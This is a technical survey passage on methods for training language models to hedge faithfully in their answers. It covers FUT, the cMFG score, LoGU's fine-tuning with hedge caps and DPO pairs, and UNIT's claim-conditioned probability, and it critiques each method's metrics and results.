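This test is weakest on the hardest questions. If a model names a different person almost every time, two sets of its answers barely overlap, so the baseline is already close to its maximum of 1 and leaves little room to detect a real shift. The automatic grouping was also imperfect. On ten questions that the researchers grouped by hand, the chance-corrected agreement between the two groupings was 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

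Accuracy fell slightly. OLMo2 13B answered 23.6% of the PopQA questions correctly before training, 21.9% after training with interwoven hedges, and 23.1% after training with appended ones. Across three question sets, the largest fall was 3.6 percentage points. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right name anywhere, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed it" is marked correct when Allen did direct it. This scoring is reasonable for checking whether the model still produces the same names, but it doesn't measure what a reader would learn.

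Putting the hedge first could itself lower accuracy. Suppose a model names the right director 30% of the time and scatters the rest of its answers over dozens of names. The right name is its most probable answer without hedges, but when hedges are added, most training targets for that question begin "It is impossible that" or "It is almost impossible that". A model that always picks the most probable next word may start the same way and then continue with one of the rare names. This would fit the larger drop in accuracy for interwoven hedges on PopQA, although accuracy fell by about the same amount for both versions on Natural Questions.

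Accuracy fell much more for one model in a later replication. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, ran the published FUT code on two other open models. Average accuracy across ten datasets stayed at 31% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but fell from 55% to 38% for Qwen3-8B. The datasets include mathematics and multiple-choice exams, which are very different from the one-sentence answers that FUT trains on, so this result doesn't contradict the PopQA plots. The proof covers only the training questions, and the Qwen3 result suggests that answers to other kinds of question can change considerably.

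### Measuring faithfulness

Yona and colleagues introduced the scores that FUT's evaluation uses in their 2024 study of how models word their answers. For an answer y with one or more claims, the faithfulness score is

F(y) = 1 − average of |D(a) − C(a)| over the claims a in y,

where D(a) is the claim's decisiveness, as a reader would judge it from the wording. If a reader takes "likely" to mean 0.65 and the confidence score is 0.56, the faithfulness score is 0.91. Stating the same claim as plain fact, with a decisiveness of 1, gives 0.56.

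A simple average of the faithfulness scores would favor models whose answers rarely vary, because they could do well without ever hedging. The corpus version, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), instead sorts answers into ten bins by confidence score, averages the faithfulness scores within each bin and gives the bins equal weight. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, for a cMFG of 0.5.

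Yona and colleagues treat a cMFG of 0.5 as the baseline for hedges unrelated to the model's confidence, and Eikema and colleagues follow them. That is correct for a model that never hedges, but too low for some models that hedge indiscriminately. Suppose a model begins every answer with "It is possible that", which readers take as 50%. Its error is 0.5 when its confidence is 0 or 1 and falls to zero when its confidence is 0.5. The average error across the scale is 0.25, so its cMFG is 0.75. A model that chose a decisiveness between 0 and 1 at random would score about 0.67. Random hedging scores 0.5 only if the model always chooses either complete certainty or complete denial.

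The cMFG score can also be too low. Gani and colleagues point out that it assigns values to empty bins, so a perfectly faithful model whose confidence scores all lie between 0.6 and 1.0 would score well below 1. Their revised score, cMFG*, weights bins by width to correct for this.

### Results on PopQA

Eikema and colleagues tested three open models on 932 PopQA questions that they had not used for training. The plain prompt was an instruction to answer in one sentence, and the hedging prompt added an instruction to hedge if uncertain. The fine-tuned models received only the plain prompt. The researchers used GPT-5 to rate decisiveness and identify contradictions. Its decisiveness ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their own labels on 100 answers, and its contradiction judgments were correct for 92 of 100 pairs.

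| Model | Original, plain prompt | Original, hedging prompt | FUT, interwoven | FUT, appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Interwoven hedges raised cMFG well above either prompt's level for all three models. Appended hedges did the same for the OLMo models but only matched the hedging prompt for Tülu3. OLMo2 13B scored about as well on two other sets of short trivia questions.

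These gains look less impressive given that always using "possible" would score 0.75. But the hedges still seem to follow agreement between samples. With interwoven hedges, only 50 of OLMo2 13B's 932 answers had a faithfulness score below 0.5, meaning that decisiveness and confidence were more than half the scale apart. If the same hedges were shuffled randomly among the answers, about a fifth would score below 0.5, assuming that confidence scores are distributed roughly like the hedges.

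With appended hedges, 196 answers fell below 0.5, and 72% of those used "impossible" or "almost impossible". Eikema and colleagues suggest that interwoven hedges are easier to learn because they are more natural. Measurement may also contribute, because GPT-5 might treat the first sentence of an appended target such as "She worked for the Corvin Bridge Company. It is impossible." as a plain assertion. The examples in GPT-5's instructions all place the hedge inside the sentence, and the researchers checked its ratings only on interwoven answers.

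Most of the tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. With interwoven hedges, OLMo2 13B scored 0.78 under greedy decoding, 0.76 when it sampled from its full distribution, and 0.80 with nucleus sampling, which excludes the least probable words. So the hedges suit its less common answers about as well as the ones from greedy decoding, which was the aim of training on every sample.

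The choice of words also made little difference. Replacing the nine hedges with phrases such as "doubtful", "maybe" and "good chance" gave 0.80, as did mixing the two lists at random. The examples in GPT-5's instructions changed to match the new words, so these results show that a model can learn another vocabulary, but not that human readers would interpret it as intended.

A numerical version of the method scored 0.81 on cMFG. It adds a small network to OLMo2 13B that predicts the confidence score from the model's internal representation of the question and answer. Only 8 of the network's 932 predictions were off by more than half the scale, but none was above 0.80, and 87% were between 0.10 and 0.55. Training on noisy scores with a squared-error penalty encourages such cautious predictions, and cMFG penalizes them only lightly. A score of 0.81 against 0.78 therefore doesn't show that the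 numerical version is better at telling certain answers from uncertain ones.

The interwoven version was less faithful than the original model on 94 questions. The largest losses came where the model's samples mostly agreed. An unhedged statement is nearly right there, so almost any hedge lowers the score. "Very likely" appeared in 27% of the 94 answers, compared with 7.5% of all answers. But it also appeared in 16% of the 50 answers that scored below 0.5, where such hedges often overstated the model's confidence. The trained model therefore sounds too unsure in some answers and too sure in others.

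### What longer answers would need

All these experiments use short answers, nearly all with a single claim, so building FUT's training data did not require claim extraction. Eikema and colleagues leave long answers to future work.

A long-form version would first need a way to handle samples that don't mention a claim. Only one biography mentions Marant's Aldous Medal, but FUT's table would label it "certain" because none of the others contradict it. Short answers can have the same problem, since GPT-5 is instructed to count a refusal to answer as no contradiction. If the model refused nine times out of ten, its one real answer would receive the highest possible score. One solution would be to ask about each claim separately, for example by sampling ten answers to "What awards did Ilse Marant win?"

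A long-form method would also have to make the hedged claims form a readable paragraph. FUT joins them together, so a biography could contain fifteen consecutive sentences beginning "It is". An editor would cut the weakest claims, such as "It is impossible that she won the Aldous Medal". But dropping a claim changes what the answer asserts, so n(f(y)) would no longer equal n(y), and the proof that training leaves the model's answers unchanged would fail.

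Evaluation would cost more too. Eikema and colleagues paid about $25 for GPT-5 to assess roughly 1,000 short answers, each compared with 20 samples. Assessing the same number of biographies with fifteen claims each would take fifteen times as many comparisons and cost about $375 at the same price per comparison, plus the added cost of processing longer texts.

Liu and Cohan (2026) address part of the problem by comparing each sentence with the full text of every sampled answer, so the samples don't have to make the same claims in the same order. They use this to measure existing models rather than to train new ones. A sample that never mentions a claim still counts as agreeing with it.

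Liu and colleagues first train a model to write a confidence score after each sentence. The main reward is for scores that match sample agreement, with smaller rewards for accuracy, calibration and correct formatting. The model also predicts what share of its scores will fall within 0.10 of the measured agreement, and training gives more weight to faithful answers for which that prediction is accurate. Another language model then turns the scores into hedges and edits the whole response, so it can vary the phrasing and adapt it to the reader.

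On the two models used in the FUT replication, this method averaged a cMFG* of 0.82 and 0.83 over the ten datasets, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for FUT. Human raters preferred its hedging to FUT's in about 96% of comparisons, and the researchers observed that FUT tended to repeat the same phrases, especially in longer answers. The faithfulness comparison is not quite even, because FUT was trained only on PopQA, whereas the new method was first trained with supervision on 200 questions from each of the ten datasets, using measured sample agreement as the target scores.

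The new method also does not extend to full biographies. Liu and colleagues limited most test answers to 256 tokens, or under 200 words, and the method gives each sentence a single score. "She was born in Ghent and worked for the Corvin Bridge Company" would get one score for both claims, even if every sample agreed on the birthplace and half disagreed on the employer. CURE, by Liu and Wang, scores such claims separately in long answers, but it trains the scores to match a fact-checker's verdicts instead of the agreement among the model's own samples.

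## Rewriting claims that fail a fact check

CURE turns a fact-checker's verdicts into numbers. *LoGU*, a 2024 paper by Yang, Zhang and colleagues that appeared at the ACL conference in 2025, uses them to word the training target. The target states the claims that pass and replaces some of those that fail with "I am not sure when" or a similar phrase. The method doesn't test whether the model would give the same answer again.

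Models seldom hedge in long answers, and when they do, they often hedge facts they have learned. The researchers train two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, using SFT to try to correct the first fault and DPO for the second.

### Checking, revising and reassembling

GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, edits the answers. It splits each answer into claims and checks them with FActScore, an existing procedure that retrieves passages for each claim from a source such as Wikipedia or Google search. GPT-4o then judges whether the passages support the claim. The only labels are supported and refuted, so a true claim that the passages don't mention will probably count as refuted.

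The next step rewrites refuted claims using ten hand-written patterns. For example, "She was born on August 15, 1974" becomes "I am not sure when she was born". This removes the model's guess, whereas Band and colleagues' summaries and the FUT targets keep it and attach a degree of doubt. If a claim has no date or place to remove, the guess stays in a "whether" clause, as in the prompt's example, "It is unclear whether Chief Jones is a respected figure."

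All these hedges have the same strength. The researchers argue that a 10% and a 50% chance of error both warn the reader, that people struggle to tell 60% from 80%, and that frequent percentages would tire readers. The first reason is weak for a reader who has to act. The reader in the earlier example, who should answer only above 70% confidence, should answer at a 10% chance of error and decline at 50%. But "I am not sure when she was born" gives no date to act on, so there is no claim for a percentage to describe.

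Finally, GPT-4o joins the claims into paragraphs. Its instructions are to include every claim on the list, add no new ones, and vary how it phrases the doubts.

One of the published training examples, about the philosopher Leibniz, shows how rewriting can introduce errors. The original answer credits him with contributions to "physics, law, and diplomacy". The training target drops law and says it is not clear whether he contributed to physics and diplomacy, though he contributed to both. It also states that he developed calculus independently of Newton, then expresses doubt about whether he invented "the Leibniz calculus". One example isn't enough to tell how common such errors are, but training on this one teaches a model to express doubt about facts it had right.

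### The cap on hedges

A biography with 28 refuted claims would be tedious to read if it hedged all of them. The researchers therefore set a target ratio α, the share of claims in the finished answer that may be hedges. With S supported claims and R refuted ones, the number of hedges is

min(α / (1 − α) × S, R).

The first term comes from the definition of the ratio. If an answer has S plain claims and h hedges, the hedged share is h / (S + h), and setting this share equal to α gives h = αS / (1 − α). The training data use α = 0.2, which allows one hedge for every four supported claims.

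Suppose a full biography of Ilse Marant contains 16 supported claims and 28 refuted ones, roughly the average mix in Mistral's biographies. The cap is 0.25 × 16, or four hedges, so the procedure discards the other 24 refuted claims. The target has 20 claims, four of them hedged, with no indication that more than half of the original claims are missing.

The cap takes effect only when refuted claims make up more than 20% of the answer. Mistral's average answer on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, has about 28 supported claims and 4.6 refuted ones. The cap for an answer of that length is seven, so the target can hedge every refuted claim. As a result, the model learns to express doubt about its errors on easy subjects but not about most of its errors on hard ones.

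The procedure picks the claims to hedge at random. Marant's birthplace has a one-in-seven chance of becoming "I am not sure where she was born", the same chance as a minor detail. To use more of the possible variants, the researchers train on up to five random versions of each answer. If they drew five independently, there would still be a 46% chance that none of them hedged the birthplace.

### Good, original and bad versions

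SFT uses only the targets described so far. DPO also needs worse answers, and the researchers use two kinds. One is the model's original answer, which states everything without hedging. The other is a deliberately bad version that hedges supported claims and states refuted ones as fact.

In the bad version, supported claims become hedges, and the cap limits them to a quarter of the number of refuted claims. With 28 refuted claims, up to seven of Marant's supported claims can become hedges. As the paper describes it, the bad version contains only those seven hedges and the 28 refuted claims, so the other nine supported claims are left out.

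| Version | Supported, stated plainly | Refuted, stated plainly | Hedged | Left out | Claims in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 16 | 0 | 4 refuted | 24 refuted | 20 |
| Original | 16 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Bad | 0 | 28 | 7 supported | 9 supported | 35 |

These versions form three preference pairs: good over original, good over bad, and original over bad. The first pair rewards hedging or omitting false statements. The last rewards stating a true claim plainly instead of hedging it, which should stop the model from hedging everything.

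For each pair, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [r(better) − r(worse)]).

Here r(y) is the logarithm of the factor by which answer y's probability has changed since SFT, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its SFT version. At the start, both r values are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.1, for example, if training multiplies the better answer's probability by 148 and divides the worse one's by 148, each r changes by 5, the difference is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31.

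The loss compares whole answers, so it doesn't isolate which difference made one better. For Marant, the good version differs from the original in its four hedges, but it also has fewer than half as many claims. A model can reduce the loss by learning to hedge, to write less, or both.

On easy questions the bad version creates the opposite problem. For the average LongFact answer, it would contain the 4.6 refuted claims and about one hedged true claim, while the good and original versions each have 33 claims. Almost any answer of normal length looks better than one this short, wherever its hedges are. LongFact supplies 19,096 of the 23,562 DPO examples for Mistral, so if the researchers followed the description exactly, most of the bad versions teach the model little about where to hedge. The pairs in *LoVeC* avoid this because they differ only in their confidence scores.

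For Mistral, SFT uses 38,678 examples. Both stages change only the attention layers, which govern how the model combines information from different parts of the text. The researchers leave the other main layers unchanged because earlier work found that they hold much of a model's factual knowledge. They want to change how the model expresses the limits of its knowledge, not the knowledge itself, although changing attention can still affect which facts the model retrieves. rhyang2021's *Uncertain-Mistral-7B* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face describes the released weights as fine-tuned on selected samples from the dataset, so they may not match the tested model exactly.

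### Factual accuracy and uncertain accuracy

Factual accuracy (FA) covers the claims that the model states without a hedge:

FA = supported claims / (supported claims + refuted claims).

Marant's original biography has an FA of 16/44, or 36%, and the good version has an FA of 16/16, or 100%. Deleting the four hedges from the good version would leave its FA at 100%. A model therefore gets the same FA whether it says "I am not sure" about a subject or leaves the subject out.

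Uncertain accuracy (UA) covers the hedges:

UA = hedged claims that the model does not know / all hedged claims.

Some versions of the paper call this measure uncertain precision. To check whether a hedge was justified, the researchers turn the hedged claim into a short question, such as "When was the company founded?", and put it to the original model. If the answer is wrong, the model lacks the fact and the hedge was justified. Vague hedges, such as doubt about someone's "early life", don't count as justified, because the researchers want the model to name the specific detail it lacks.

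UA depends on whether claims are true, so it is closer to calibration than to faithfulness. Hedging a mistake that the model makes consistently, such as the claim that Marant was born in Ghent, will usually raise UA.

The short question can also be easier than writing the long answer. The researchers cite evidence that models judge facts better than they produce them, and conclude that a model that fails the short question is very unlikely to get the fact right in a long answer. But a model may pass the short question and still get the fact wrong in a biography, and a hedge that prevented this mistake would count against the model.

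Suppose a model hasn't learned 60% of the facts it would put in a biography, and it hedges ten of the biography's facts at random. On average, six of the hedges will be justified, for a UA of 60%. On a subject where the model lacks only 15% of the facts, random hedging would score 15%. A UA of 60% could therefore mean no skill in the first case and considerable skill in the second.

### Results on three test sets

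The biographies cover 500 people with Wikipedia pages, some famous and some obscure. LongFact has 1,140 questions, and WildHallu has 7,917 entities taken from conversations with chatbots. The training data come from the same three collections.

Each cell in the table gives FA, UA and the number of wrong claims per answer. "Prompted" models were told to express doubt about anything unfamiliar. "Draft, then edit" is Self-Refine, an existing technique in which the model writes an answer and revises it, here to mark what it is unsure about.

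| Model and method | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 38.8 / – / 27.9 | 86.2 / – / 4.6 | 71.5 / – / 8.3 |
| Mistral, prompted | 43.6 / 76.6 / 22.3 | 88.5 / 29.9 / 1.9 | 75.4 / 48.6 / 5.2 |
| Mistral, draft, then edit | 38.3 / 57.4 / 27.2 | 86.2 / 42.4 / 4.6 | 72.4 / 50.6 / 8.3 |
| Mistral, SFT | 54.5 / 77.1 / 11.4 | 88.6 / 43.5 / 3.2 | 79.2 / 51.1 / 5.7 |
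| Mistral, DPO only | 68.7 / 76.6 / – | 91.8 / 46.8 / – | 83.4 / 52.2 / – |
| Mistral, SFT and DPO | 65.4 / 80.7 / 6.5 | 91.3 / 54.6 / 2.1 | 84.4 / 61.8 / 3.5 |
| Llama, original | 51.9 / – / 20.4 | 85.5 / – / 7.5 | 74.4 / – / 6.2 |
| Llama, prompted | 53.8 / 65.4 / 14.9 | 89.3 / 30.4 / 2.7 | 78.7 / 45.8 / 3.3 |
| Llama, draft, then edit | 51.8 / 40.5 / 18.8 | 85.0 / 27.2 / 6.4 | 77.0 / 28.7 / 5.1 |
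| Llama, SFT | 58.5 / 69.7 / 11.5 | 87.5 / 44.8 / 4.5 | 78.9 / 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Llama, DPO only | 74.8 / 62.4 / – | 90.1 / 42.1 / – | 83.6 / 46.7 / – |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 71.4 / 70.9 / 4.8 | 91.5 / 47.5 / 2.4 | 86.0 / 52.8 / 2.7 |

The full method has the highest UA for both models on all three sets. Its FA is also higher than the original model's, by 27 points on Mistral's biographies and by 5 on LongFact, where there were fewer errors to remove.

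Mistral's raw UA is much higher in biographies (80.7%) than on LongFact (54.6%), but this doesn't show that its hedges are much better placed, because random hedging would also score differently on the two. The original model's error rate roughly estimates the share of facts it doesn't know, and so the UA that random hedging would achieve. The last column shows how much of the gap between random hedging and a perfect score each model closes, (UA − random) / (100 − random).

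| Model and test set | Estimated UA of random hedging | UA after SFT and DPO | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 61.2 | 80.7 | 50% |
| Mistral, LongFact | 13.8 | 54.6 | 47% |
| Mistral, WildHallu | 28.5 | 61.8 | 47% |
| Llama, biographies | 48.1 | 70.9 | 44% |
| Llama, LongFact | 14.5 | 47.5 | 39% |
| Llama, WildHallu | 25.6 | 52.8 | 37% |

By this measure, Mistral places its hedges about equally well on all three sets, and Llama does too, with a little more variation. All six results are clearly better than chance. The baseline is only approximate, because a model's error rate in long answers may differ from its error rate on short questions. If models do better on direct questions, the true baseline is lower and the hedges look better. Asking the original model short questions about a random sample of all its claims, hedged or not, would determine the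 true baseline with little extra work.

Even beating a well-measured baseline wouldn't show that a model recognizes which individual facts it doesn't know, since it might beat the baseline just by habitually hedging dates. *UNCLE* describes a further difficulty in comparing models. In open-ended answers, different models discuss different aspects of a subject and express doubt about different things, so their UA scores may rest on different sets of facts. *UNCLE* pairs its long-form questions with short ones that have known answers, to make the comparison fairer.

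### What DPO adds to SFT

The researchers describe DPO as the stage that puts hedges in the right places. Its gains in UA over SFT alone vary widely, from 11.1 points for Mistral on LongFact to 1.2 for Llama on biographies. In the Llama biographies, DPO hardly improved the model's choice of what to hedge, but it cut the number of wrong claims from 11.5 to 4.8.

A case study on Aegon the Conqueror, a fictional king, is meant to show the benefit. The original answer correctly gives his birth year as 27 BC. The SFT model's answer omits the year and expresses uncertainty about exactly when he was born. The model with both stages restores the correct year but adds an unneeded hedge, "though I am not sure when exactly this event occurred". Its hedge about Aegon's parents, whom the original answer misidentified, is a clearer improvement.

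Using DPO without SFT lowers UA in all six comparisons, by between 4.1 and 9.6 points. The researchers say that a model trained this way "does not effectively express uncertainty" and that its UA falls below that of SFT alone, though the latter is true in only three of the six cases. However, DPO alone has higher FA than the full method on biographies for both models, and slightly higher FA on LongFact for Mistral.

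DPO alone probably produces weaker hedging because the original models almost never hedge. DPO only has to widen the gap in probability between the two answers in a pair, and it can do so by making the worse answer less likely while the hedged one stays unlikely too. Running SFT first makes hedged answers common enough for DPO to refine. DPO alone can still teach a model to avoid doubtful claims, which would explain its high FA.

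DPO also works less well with training answers taken from another model, which bears on whether the hedges reflect what a particular model knows.

### Editing a finished answer

Asking the model to edit its own draft barely helps. Mistral's biographies contain 27.2 wrong claims after editing, compared with 27.9 without it, and FA falls slightly. UA is 57.4% for Mistral's biographies and 40.5% for Llama's, both below the estimates for random hedging. If those estimates are right, the edits fell on facts the models knew somewhat more often than random edits would have.

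This is a weak form of editing, however, because the model gets no sample agreement or fact-checker verdict to guide it, and the worked example in its instructions contains no hedge. The example's draft gives the birth date and birthplace of the drug lord Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, and the revision leaves them out. A model that imitated the example would shorten its answer instead of marking doubts. The poor results are therefore little evidence of how an editor would perform if it first measured which claims are weak, as the full sampling procedure would at answer time.

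Other prompts did better. A prompt with ten examples, each pairing a hedged answer with an unhedged one, gave Llama an FA of 60.6% on biographies, above the 58.5% it reached with SFT. Its UA was only 46.3%, about the level expected by chance.

### Where the missing claims went

According to the *LoGU* abstract, the method "maintains the comprehensiveness of responses". The researchers support this with counts of claims and length for Mistral.

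| Test set | Version | Correct | Wrong | Hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 17.7 | 27.9 | – | 45.6 |
| | SFT | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 28.8 |
| | SFT and DPO | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 25.2 |
| LongFact | Original | 28.4 | 4.6 | – | 33.0 |
| | SFT | 24.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 31.4 |
| | SFT and DPO | 21.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 29.2 |
| WildHallu | Original | 20.8 | 8.3 | – | 29.1 |
| | SFT | 21.9 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 30.1 |
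| | SFT and DPO | 18.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 26.9 |

Mistral's biographies lost 21.4 wrong claims on average and gained 6.3 hedges. Even if every hedge replaced a wrong claim, the other 15, or 70% of the reduction, would have disappeared without any sign to the reader. The biographies also lost about five correct claims, close to a third of the original number, and their average length fell from 401 tokens to 256. The researchers see no harm in this, because so much of the original text was wrong.

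The trained model omits wrong claims more often than correct ones. It states 69% as many correct claims as before but only 23% as many wrong ones, whereas omitting claims at random would have kept FA near 39%. It has learned to tell the two apart to a useful degree, and it uses that ability mainly to decide what to leave out. Its training targets for hard subjects follow the same pattern. The Marant target, for example, omits six refuted claims for each one it hedges.

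The paper's argument looks stronger on LongFact, where the total number of claims stays fairly steady, but that total includes hedges such as "I am not sure when it opened". Each answer has 6.6 fewer correct facts, a drop of 23%, and 2.5 fewer wrong ones. With a UA of 54.6%, between two and three of the 5.4 hedges per answer either concern something the model could have answered correctly or are too vague to count.

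After DPO, LongFact answers also contain more hedging than the training targets should. Refuted claims make up 14% of the claims in the original answers, so targets that hedge all of them would hedge 14% of their claims. The model hedges 10% of its claims after SFT and 18% after DPO. DPO appears to make the model hedge more than the answers it was meant to imitate, perhaps because the good version is preferred to the original in every pair that contains both.

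WildHallu best supports the claim that the method preserves content. Wrong claims fall by 4.8 per answer, hedges rise by nearly the same number, and only 1.9 correct claims disappear. The answers also grow from 212 tokens to 267.

Whether these trades are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong claim does. Ignoring any value in the hedges themselves, the trained biographies are better if a wrong claim does more than a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. For WildHallu the threshold is about 0.4. For LongFact a wrong claim must do at least 2.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good, which may be true for medical questions but is unlikely to be for trivia.

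The published counts cover only Mistral, but the number of correct claims can be calculated from FA and the number of wrong claims as wrong × FA / (1 − FA). This formula closely reproduces Mistral's counts. For Llama, it shows correct claims falling from about 22 to 12 in biographies, from 44 to 25 on LongFact and from 18 to 16 on WildHallu. Llama therefore loses more than 40% of its correct claims in biographies and on LongFact.

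The same calculation helps explain why the full method doesn't always have the fewest wrong claims. In two cases, a prompted model made fewer errors than the trained version by saying much less. On LongFact, the prompted Mistral makes 1.9 errors per answer and gives about 14 correct facts, compared with 2.1 and 22 for the trained version. On WildHallu, Llama prompted with example pairs makes 2.3 errors and gives about 12 correct facts, compared with 2.7 and 16.

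### Human ratings and the choice of ratio

Three students with computer science degrees rated Mistral's answers to 100 questions for helpfulness and fluency, on scales from 1 to 5. They compared the original model, the prompted model and two versions of the fully trained one, whose training data had hedge ratios of 20% and 60%. The 20% version was rated the most helpful, and its ratings varied the least, but it was rated slightly less fluent than the original. The 60% version scored noticeably lower than the 20% version on both scales.

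The 60% ratio allows 1.5 hedges for each supported claim. Marant's target would then hedge 24 of the 28 refuted claims and omit the other four, so 24 of its 40 claims would be hedged. Hedging all 28 would take a ratio of 64%. The 60% version would reveal far more of the gaps in the model's knowledge than the 20% version, but it would be much more tiresome to read. The ratings suggest that readers prefer an answer that leaves most of the gaps unmentioned to one that mentions them all, although the researchers tested no ratio between 20% and 60%.

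The helpfulness scores can't show that hedges help people in ordinary use. The raters saw every claim highlighted as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and were instructed to base their scores on the proportions of the three and to treat expressing uncertainty as generally better than giving incorrect information. A rater who followed these instructions would almost automatically favor answers with a high FA. This may also partly explain why the raters agreed so strongly, with a chance-corrected score of 0.76 out of a possible 1.

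Ordinary readers see no highlighting, so they must use the hedges to guess which unhedged statements to trust. In Mistral's trained biographies, about a third of the unhedged statements are still wrong (6.5 of 18.8). A reader who sees six hedges and assumes the model has checked everything else would trust too many of those statements. Researchers could test this by showing people the same biography with and without its hedges, without highlighting, and asking which statements they would rely on.

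## Leaving weak claims out or listing them at the end

*LoGU* omits most of a model's errors on hard subjects without telling the reader. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods, together called UNIT, that separate omission from warning. One removes doubtful claims from the training answers, and the other keeps every claim and names the doubtful ones in a closing note.

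The methods described so far rewrite answers that a language model produced. UNIT edits answers that people wrote for instruction fine-tuning, in which a raw model learns to follow requests by imitating good examples. These answers can be accurate and still contain details the model has barely encountered. One answer in LIMA, a set of about 1,000 such examples, cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for a statement about brain cells. Training on it may teach a model to supply obscure citations whether or not it knows any, a risk that other research on unfamiliar training examples has studied. UNIT therefore measures how familiar a claim is to the model, not whether it is true.

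### Scoring a claim from word probabilities

UNIT uses claim-conditioned probability (CCP) instead of sample agreement, which would work poorly on these answers because people include many details that none of the model's samples would mention. To compute CCP, the model reads the finished answer and, at each word or word fragment, assigns probabilities to the alternatives it might have written there. The score is calculated from those probabilities, so it takes one pass through the text and no sampled answers.

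Some alternatives have nothing to do with doubt about a fact. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, who introduced CCP, separate uncertainty about which kind of claim to make, how to phrase it, and which fact to state. CCP is meant to keep only the last. A smaller model judges whether each alternative has the same meaning as the original word, contradicts it, or does neither. For a word x,

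CCP(x) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)],

and the uncertainty of the whole claim is 1 − Π CCP(x), where Π multiplies the values for all the words in the claim.

Suppose an answer states that Ilse Marant was born in Ghent. After "born in", the model gives "Ghent" a probability of 54%, the Dutch spelling "Gent" 9%, "Bruges" 7% and "1921" 30%. The score excludes "1921" because a year would begin a different kind of claim, and it counts the two spellings of Ghent together, which gives 0.63 / 0.70, or 0.90. The raw probability of "Ghent" would have made the model look much less sure. Nine of the ten sampled biographies also named Ghent, and the two measures should roughly agree when a claim depends on a single word.

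Counting support and CCP can differ widely on other claims. The Aldous Medal claim had a sample agreement of only 0.1, but CCP might score it highly because, once the text reads "she won the", the score reflects only which prize the model would name. The model could give one name a high probability while being very uncertain whether Marant won anything.

CCP also takes the earlier text as given, so an early mistake can make a later one look certain. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model that wrongly computes a as 3 instead of 4 can then look certain that a + 1 is 4. Similarly, a false birthplace can make a false school in the same city look certain. Fresh samples help somewhat because they may not repeat the first mistake. But *IUQ* (2026) points out that counting samples also ignores how earlier false statements in an answer affect later claims.

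The formula requires the model's probabilities, whereas sampling requires only its text. The formula is also sensitive to length, because each extra word multiplies the score by at most 1. Ten words with a probability of 0.75 each give a product of 0.056, which is close to the median for claims in LFRQA. This dataset contains 14,016 human-written answers on subjects such as biomedicine, finance and technology. (The published values are negative, apparently because the product's sign was reversed.) A typical claim in a good answer would therefore have an uncertainty of about 0.95, which makes sense only for ranking claims, not as a 95% chance of error.

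Wu and colleagues set the threshold by rank, labeling a claim uncertain if its score is above the 75th percentile for the dataset. For LFRQA, that means a product below about 0.0025. A quarter of the claims therefore count as uncertain however much the model knows, so a strong model's uncertain claims might include some it can reliably recall.

The ranking is only moderately good at finding errors. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) found in *Kernel Token Contradiction* that CCP performed best overall among the probability-based methods they tested in four languages. But even when they set it to catch at most a fifth of the false claims, only about 69% of the claims it flagged were false on average. The step that compares meanings can also take longer than generating the answer, though this matters less when it runs only once to prepare training data.

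### Removing the unfamiliar claims

In UNITcut, the version that leaves weak claims out, GPT-4o joins the remaining claims into a fluent answer. If no claims remain, the training target is an apology with no information. Wu and colleagues apply this only to requests for information, because CCP measures uncertainty poorly in stories, mathematics or code. All of LFRQA's examples are requests for information, but only 171 of LIMA's 1,022 are.

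They fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on between 10% and 100% of LFRQA, with and without LIMA. They then tested the models on writing 500 biographies and describing 500 entities from WildHallu. Truthfulness is the share of claims that a fact-checker marks as supported. To measure informativeness, GPT-4o compares each answer with one from a model trained on LIMA, ignoring whether either is true. The informativeness score is the share of wins plus half the share of ties.

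Removing unfamiliar claims raised truthfulness in all 32 comparisons, by between 1.1 and 20.9 percentage points. Llama gained the most. As the share of LFRQA rose from 10% to 100%, Llama's truthfulness on biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2% with ordinary training but rose from 59.7% to 70.5% with unfamiliar claims removed.

The table shows the change in points relative to ordinary training for models trained on all of LFRQA without LIMA. It includes UNITref, the listing version, whose answers the researchers scored without the closing note.

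| Model and version | Truthfulness, biographies | Truthfulness, WildHallu | Informativeness, biographies | Informativeness, WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, claims removed | +20.4 | +15.1 | −5.6 | −8.4 |
| Llama, claims listed | −0.3 | +4.7 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen, claims removed | +4.9 | +2.5 | −7.8 | +5.3 |
| Qwen, claims listed | −4.7 | −1.3 | −11.5 | −1.8 |

Removing claims made Llama's answers less informative in every comparison, but made Qwen's more informative in 11 of 16. The judge of informativeness was told to ignore whether claims were true, so it also gives credit for invented detail.

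Wu and colleagues conclude that the unfamiliar claims caused the models to make false statements. The experiment doesn't fully isolate that cause, because UNITcut also shortens the training answers and replaces much of the human writing with GPT-4o's. Models trained on shorter answers may attempt fewer obscure facts. A fairer comparison would remove a random quarter of the claims and have GPT-4o rewrite the rest in the same way. The researchers don't report such a comparison or how many claims the trained models make.

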